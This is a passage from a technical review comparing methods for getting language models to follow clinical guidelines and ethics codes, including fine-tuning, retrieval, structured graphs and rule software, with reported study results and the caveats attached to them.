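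Two model judges also checked whether each answer gave the right reason. They passed 58.9% and 60.1% of MedGuideX's answers, while 68.3% recommended the right action. Some correct recommendations therefore had missing or faulty reasons, which a doctor who checks only the recommendation wouldn't notice.

### Rules made of numbers

A fine-tuned model can follow a rule almost perfectly when the rule is a calculation. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, used scoring rules from intensive care. One of them, SOFA, gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points according to measurements such as bilirubin, a marker of liver function. Under another rule, a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, if their SOFA total rises by at least two points.

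The researchers used a template to turn real patient records into step-by-step calculations and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 15,000 of them. For comparison, larger models received the rules and one worked example in the prompt. The table gives the share of correct SOFA totals:

| Task | Fine-tuned Llama 8B | Llama 70B, prompted | Qwen3.6-27B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the first 24 hours | 97.9% | 23.6% | 44.1% |
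| The same, with exceptions to the rules | 97.9% | 14.5% | 40.7% |
| Predict the score for the next 24 hours | 20.3% | 17.6% | 21.9% |

The exceptions adjust an organ's score for patients with certain chronic diseases or treatments. The fine-tuned model learned them from examples, without being given explicit rules. In a separate test with invented exceptions, it applied them correctly to diagnosis codes it had not seen, as long as the codes belonged to a familiar class.

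The comparison is unequal because one model was given 15,000 examples and the others were given one. A small program would also do the arithmetic perfectly. Staniek and colleagues say they don't want to replace a calculator, and that the method is for unwritten exceptions that doctors make in practice. Doctors' corrections of this kind weren't available, so the researchers simulated them.

Diagnosing sepsis early means predicting tomorrow's measurements, and no amount of practice with the rule supplies those. Even with a separate forecasting program attached, the model's F1 for sepsis was only 0.31 (last row of the table), about the same as a conventional statistical method. The researchers left out guidelines that depend on clinical judgement, imaging or descriptions of symptoms.

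### When the guideline changes

Ranzani and colleagues published a revised score, SOFA-2, in 2025. A model trained on the original score still has the old thresholds in its weights. A developer who has kept the rules as functions or templates can update them, generate new cases and train again. Retraining a small model takes a modest amount of computing, since the two stages of MedGuideX's training together took about 49 hours on eight graphics cards. Checking the new rules against the guideline and repeating the tests probably takes longer.

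Outdated advice can be hard to remove from a model. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on medical questions, 512 of which had answers that changed over time, and all eight had memorised outdated answers. Retrieval doesn't always solve this, because a model given a newer passage can still answer from what it learned in training.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, looked for the best way to write the new cases. They asked a small model about current American cancer recommendations and turned the ones it wrongly rejected into four kinds of question. The best kind gave the model several similar patients and one shared list of possible answers, so it had to match each patient to the right advice. This kind raised accuracy on a cancer staging test from 57.6% to 64.8%, while the others raised it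 to between 61.5% and 62.7%.

The same training slightly improved the model's score on a general test of clinical conversations, from 0.247 to 0.263. Two methods that edit individual facts in the weights reduced the score to 0.099 or less, and two forms of retrieval reduced it to 0.195 or less. A developer who updates a model should therefore test it on more than the clauses that changed.

The test has to be up to date too. Huang and colleagues had experts check an older benchmark, MedGUIDE, against current guidelines, and 92.2% of its liver cancer questions still had the right answer, but only 43.8% of its questions on the most common type of lung cancer did. After the update, their model's score on those lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its score on lung cancer cases with current answers rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. Anyone relying on the old benchmark would have thought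 the update had failed. Bhatt and Zitnik trained and tested their model on MedGUIDE, so some of its high accuracy may come from matching outdated advice.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests whether models give the current recommendation in three conditions: with evidence from the new guideline, with only the old recommendation, and with neither. Developers could use the same design to test a retrained model. The last condition would show whether the model has learned the new advice, and the second would show whether it abandons that advice when someone pastes in an old document.

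Retraining can't easily preserve a model's knowledge of every edition of a guideline. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models were only 25 to 54% as accurate on earlier versions of guidelines as on current ones. Retrieval is therefore a better way to answer questions about past standards.

The American lung cancer guideline has four to six new versions a year, so a model trained on its content would need retraining every two or three months. It may be better to train the model to apply whatever guideline it is given, and to include the current text with each request. In the test on unseen guidelines, MedGuideX applied the passages better than the base model did, which offers some support for this approach.

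### Why ethics codes offer fewer checkable answers

None of these studies trained a model on a code of ethics. The method needs a guideline that specifies facts someone can fill in and an action that a program can compare with the model's answer, and an ethics clause often specifies neither.

The Missouri rule on client information would be easy to write as a function, but one of its inputs would be whether the lawyer reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent a death, which is the question the lawyer needs help with. The output would also be hard to check against a stored answer. "Order a CT scan" either matches or doesn't, whereas there are countless acceptable ways to write a letter that keeps a client's secret.

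A program can still check compliance with some duties. If a code requires an adviser to list every charge, software can generate a set of charges and check that each one appears in the statement. The counterfactual method also applies here. A case in which the client has agreed to publicity can be paired with one in which she hasn't, and the two require different drafts. This pair is similar to a request that invites a breach and its harmless counterpart.

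For most other duties, the reward would have to come from a model judge, which *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the practical alternative when answers are hard to verify. The judge that Anichkov and colleagues built agreed well with specialists, but they used it only to score finished models. If a judge used in training is lenient towards answers that mention the code, the model will learn to mention the code. A developer would need fresh human checks during training and would need to test some duties with a different judge.

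Another option is to reward the model for doing what professionals did. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and Ishiyama (2026) faced a similar difficulty, because treatment planning often has no single correct decision. They based their rewards on the decisions in real patients' records, and training raised the model's score on those rewards by about 80%. This approach is riskier for a code of ethics, because a firm's files record its habits, including any breaches nobody noticed.

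Developers can also turn statutes into ordinary questions and answers. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) does this for German law, with several types of question for each provision and a record of the law and section behind every answer. Such a record is useful for any code, because developers can use it to find and replace the affected cases when a clause changes. But these questions mainly teach a model to recall the law, which doesn't ensure that the model will follow it.

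Checking a model's answer may miss part of the duty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that the right drug may depend on whether someone first checked the patient's kidneys and allergies. Similarly, a lawyer's assistant might produce an acceptable post about a case without asking whether the client had consented. To teach the model to ask, the developer has to leave that information out of some cases and reward the model for requesting it.

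## Comparing the methods on the same task

The best guide to choosing a method would be an experiment that gave one model the same code in every form and scored whether it followed each clause. Nobody seems to have run one. Several medical studies compare two or more methods on the same cases, but each leaves some methods out, and they score different things.

Oniani, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, tried three ways of giving models a guideline on treating COVID-19 outside hospital. Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, worked with the American College of Radiology's criteria for ordering scans. Xu, Dumontier and Sun (2025) report another comparison in *Using Clinical Guidelines, domain ontology, and LLMs for Personalized Leukemia Treatment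 Recommendations*. The table lists the main results of these three studies and four others.

| Study | Task | Model | Measure | Baseline | Gain with each method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Diagnosis and exam questions | Qwen3.5-9B | Correct answers, average of four tests | 53.3% | Retrieval 0.8 points; three examples 0.8; training on guideline text −4.8; trees the model writes itself −13.1; training on executed cases 5.6 |
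| Xu and colleagues | Leukaemia treatment | GPT-4 | Key terms, scored 0 to 1 | 0.475 | Retrieval 0.074; structured text with stepwise reasoning 0.156; graph 0.187 |
| Oniani and colleagues | COVID-19 treatment | GPT-4 | F-score for the treatment | 0.47 | Graph written as code 0.36; if-else text 0.50; question tree 0.53 |
| Yao and colleagues | Choice of scan | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Scans that match the criteria | Model picks the scan | Software looks up the scan: at least 40% |
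| Bergamaschi and colleagues | Management plans | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Plans that follow the recommendations | 83.1% | Web search and merged drafts 1.5 points; extracts the model selects 8.2; the right extract 13.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Lung cancer scenarios | A 7–8B model | Exact scenario | 38.3% | Rules in the prompt 21.2 points; rule program 41.6 |
| Staniek and colleagues | Organ failure score | Llama 8B | Correct totals | 11.1% | Fine-tuning 86.8 points |

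The baseline models had no guideline, except that Lu and colleagues' model had a list of the scenarios and the model in the last row had the scoring rule and one worked example. The scales differ from row to row, so the gains are comparable only within a row.

### Training compared with prompting

MedGuideX, the model trained on cases produced by executing rules, appears to win clearly in the first row, but its developers also set up the competing methods and used weak versions of most of them.

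For retrieval, Shen and colleagues used a search that only matched words. The stored passages could run to about 4,500 words, but the model received 700 characters, or roughly 100 words, from each of three. The stored documents may also have been of little use, because 607 of the 841 came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while one of the four tests consists entirely of patients with appendicitis or one of three other causes of acute abdominal pain. The three worked examples were the same for every question, so they usually had nothing to do with the patient.

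The largest loss came from an adaptation of CPGPrompt, Deng and colleagues' question-tree method. They checked their trees by hand, but in this comparison the nine-billion-parameter model had to write a new tree for every patient from three retrieved recommendations, and the tree had to end in a diagnosis. The result is good evidence against letting a small model improvise its own trees, but not against using trees that someone has checked.

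The loss from training on guideline text is easier to believe because Staniek and colleagues found something similar. They tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama with further training on medical text, including publications about the scoring rules. It got 7.6% of the organ failure totals right, compared with 11.1% for the ordinary Llama of the same size, although both had the rule in the prompt.

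The comparison also favours MedGuideX on two of the four tests, because Shen and colleagues used those two to choose the best of 15 combinations of data and training stages, while each rival had a single set-up. MedGuideX gained 8.7 and 6.9 points on those two tests, but only 3.6 and 3.0 on the others. The smaller gains are probably the fairer estimate, and they still exceed retrieval's gains of 0.9 and 1.7 points on the same two tests. In a four-billion-parameter version, however, retrieval and the three examples both slightly outscored the trained model on emergency diagnoses.

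On 897 published case reports, MedGuideX corrected 133 of the base model's wrong answers, but training also made it get 55 wrong that the base model had got right. None of the four tests measures whether a model follows a particular clause.

### Plain text compared with structure

Cancer guidelines consist largely of flowcharts, which lose their arrows when software extracts the text. Xu and colleagues therefore compared plain text from a leukaemia guideline with two versions that kept its structure. For one, a model described the tables and flowcharts in words. For the other, a second model turned them into a graph with a node for each decision or treatment, and the researchers corrected the graph by hand.

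GPT-4's adherence score rose at every step, from 0.475 without the guideline to 0.549 with plain text, 0.631 with structured text and 0.662 with the graph. The other two models' scores followed the same order. When the researchers introduced structured text, they also told the model to reason in four stages, so either change could account for the gain at that step.

The test had only 20 invented patients, which the researchers generated from paths through the same graph. If the graph had omitted a branch of the guideline, no test patient would have needed it. The graph method therefore had an advantage that it wouldn't have with real patients.

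The score also penalises padding only lightly. It uses a list of key terms, such as "transplantation", and gives one point for each term that the answer correctly includes or leaves out, half a point for each surplus term and nothing for each missing one. Suppose the list has ten terms and four belong in the answer. An answer that mentions all ten terms scores (4 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.70, which is more than GPT-4 averaged with the graph. An empty answer scores 0.60. The ranking of the methods may well be right, but a score of 0.662 doesn't mean that the model followed two-thirds of the guideline.

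Oniani and colleagues also found that structure helped in a test on 39 invented COVID-19 patients. Their best method used a program that sent GPT-4 one question at a time and followed the branches of a decision tree. Writing the same logic into the prompt as if-else steps did almost as well. The size of the gains over a baseline with no guideline is less reliable, because the researchers had revised the guideline with their own physicians. The baseline model therefore lacked some of the rules, and it had no worked examples either.

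### Letting software look up the answer

The radiology criteria cover 224 topics, such as suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), and list suitable scans for each. Yao and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet only to name the topic that matched a one-sentence description of a patient. Ordinary software then looked up the scan. This raised the accuracy of the chosen scans by at least 40% on each of five sets of cases, compared with asking the model for a scan directly. It also reduced unnecessary and missed scans.

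Part of that gain comes from the test's design, since the correct answers came from the same lookup table. A model that chose a scan directly had to match the table's choice without seeing it. Still, the result agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a program chose treatment scenarios better than a model with the rules in its prompt.

A lookup table can also drop conditions. The criteria give four variants for suspected pulmonary embolism, but the researchers kept only one answer per topic. For this topic, they chose the variant for patients who probably have a clot, for whom a scan is appropriate. The table would therefore also recommend a scan for a patient with a low or intermediate probability of a clot and a negative blood test, who doesn't need one. A developer who copies this method should have the model fill in the probability and the test result as well as the topic.

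The study also compared retrieval, worked examples, stepwise reasoning and fine-tuning as ways to improve the choice of topic. Stepwise reasoning helped Claude most, by up to 17%, but hardly helped Llama 3. Among the prompting methods, Llama 3 gained most from worked examples, by up to 9%. The researchers fine-tuned only Llama 3, and the version they reported was trained on just 250 cases, so this was a weak test of fine-tuning.

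### What clinicians do with the advice

Yao and colleagues then asked 23 medical students and seven emergency residents to order scans for 50 invented patients, at about a minute per patient. Every participant saw Claude's recommendation for a random half of the cases. Accuracy was 15.8% without recommendations and 25.0% with them. After adjusting for the participants and the cases, the researchers estimated the improvement at 8.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 14.0.

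The task partly explains the low scores. Participants chose from 1,150 scans, and the researchers note that the residents may not have been trained to follow these criteria. Participants also ignored much of the advice. Seeing the recommendations raised their agreement with them by only 14 points, and a better conversion helps patients only to the extent that clinicians use it.

Bergamaschi and colleagues found a larger effect with nine experienced primary care physicians. Each wrote a plan, read one from Gemini 3 Flash and could then revise their own. The share of plans that followed the recommendations rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and in specialist cases it doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. The study had no comparison group that reviewed their plans without the model's help, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Physicians also write short notes, which a judge that looks for omissions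 will mark down.

Both experiments compared advice with no advice. Neither shows whether retrieval, a rule program or training would have helped the clinicians most.

### Newer models, and the gap in law

Most of these comparisons used small or old models. Bergamaschi and colleagues provide the best evidence on recent ones, and they found that giving models the right extract from the guideline raised scores far more than extra computing did. The extract added 13.1 points to Gemini 3.8 Flash's score, while searching the web, writing four plans and merging them added 1.5. Across all seven Gemini models, web search added an average of 0.8 points and merging drafts added 2.2.

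Serious errors were rare with every method. Fewer than 1% of plans contained a major deviation, such as an unsafe dose, so the methods differed mainly in how often a plan omitted a test or picked a second-best treatment. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or a rule program, so it is unclear whether either still helps models this strong.

No comparable study seems to exist for law or for any code of ethics. MedConstBench compared ethical texts in a system prompt, and Statutory AI compared two sets of principles in a critique-and-revision loop, but neither compared conversion methods.

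### Why the rankings differ

Weaker models have more to gain from a guideline, because they start with less of the relevant knowledge, but they may be unable to use an elaborate format. In the leukaemia study, GPT-3.5 trailed GPT-4 by 0.19 without the guideline and by only 0.05 with the graph. When Oniani and colleagues wrote the COVID-19 guideline as code in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose by 0.36 and GPT-3.5's by 0.12. The question tree, which required only one small decision at a time, raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.59.

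How well a decision tree works also depends on the structure of the guideline. A tree suits COVID-19 treatment because definite facts about the patient led to each of the eight possible outcomes. It is poorly suited to diagnosing an unusual case report, since no guideline lists every disease the patient might have.

The ranking can also reverse when researchers change what they measure. Two physicians on Oniani and colleagues' team rated seven answers from each of the best combinations from 0 to 2 for errors, omissions and possible harm. GPT-4 with the question tree had chosen the right treatment every time, yet it came last with an average of 1.10, while GPT-4 with if-else steps averaged 2.00. The tree's answers did worst on omissions, so they may have named the right drug without the information a patient would need, but seven answers per combination are too few to be sure.

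Yao and colleagues similarly found that stepwise reasoning made Claude better at naming the topic but made no significant difference to its final choice of scan. For example, a model that mistakes blunt trauma for a penetrating injury still orders the right X-rays, because the criteria recommend the same ones for both.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the set-up. Yao, Chae and colleagues (2024) let each model suggest up to three scans for each of 141 emergency patients in the preprint of the same study, *Evidence Is All You Need*. Claude was right 40.8% of the time and Llama 3 33.3%. In the published version, each model named a single topic for each of 117 patients, and Llama 3 scored 61.5% against Claude's 58.0%. The patients and the expert panel also changed, so no single change explains the reversal.

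By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that models ranked in largely the same order for adherence across medical specialties. A ranking is therefore more likely to carry over to a new subject than to a new measure. A developer who wants adherence should give little weight to comparisons that scored diagnoses or key terms.

### Choosing a method for each kind of clause

These choices combine the comparisons with the evidence on individual methods. The last column marks how much of each choice is inference.

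| Kind of clause | Example | Method to try first | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite conditions and a definite action | An urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over with listed symptoms | The model fills in a form and software applies the rule | Direct comparisons in medicine |
| A recommendation with open exceptions, in a long or changing guideline | Taper benzodiazepines unless there are compelling reasons to continue | Retrieve the whole recommendation with its exceptions | Direct evidence that the right text helps; the preference over rules is partly inference |
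| A duty about what a text contains | List every charge in a client's statement | Put the clause in the system prompt and check each draft against it | Inference from separate studies |
| A duty that depends on professional judgement | Disclose a secret if the lawyer reasonably believes it will prevent a death | The model collects the facts and refers the decision | Inference |

Besides the comparisons of final scores, there is another reason to use software for definite clauses. In Staniek and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-27B scored the individual organs correctly in 65 to 98% of cases, but got only 44.1% of the totals right. One wrong organ score is enough to make the total wrong. Software avoids that problem as long as the model reads the facts correctly.

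Lu and colleagues' rule system had no such advantage when a guideline left several options open, so retrieval seems the better starting point for the second kind of clause. A rule program would also need someone to list the compelling reasons in advance, and the guideline deliberately omits such a list.

For duties about what a text contains, the system prompt is the first method to try, mainly because it is easy to set up and change. A small code fits in a prompt, so retrieval would save little and could miss the relevant clause. If the model still breaches the clause in tests, the developer can add a critique of each draft, and then training on worked cases.

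Fine-tuning has no row of its own because the decision to use it depends more on the circumstances than on the clause. It makes most sense for a small model that has to run inside a hospital or firm, or for a task that recurs thousands of times and has answers software can compute. It also works alongside retrieval, since MedGuideX applied passages from unseen guidelines better than its base model did.

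A single clause may need more than one method. For the benzodiazepine recommendation, software can check that the patient is at least 65 and has taken the drug regularly for more than two weeks. Retrieval can supply the warning against stopping abruptly, and the model can write the letter. The doctor still has to decide whether this patient has a compelling reason to continue.
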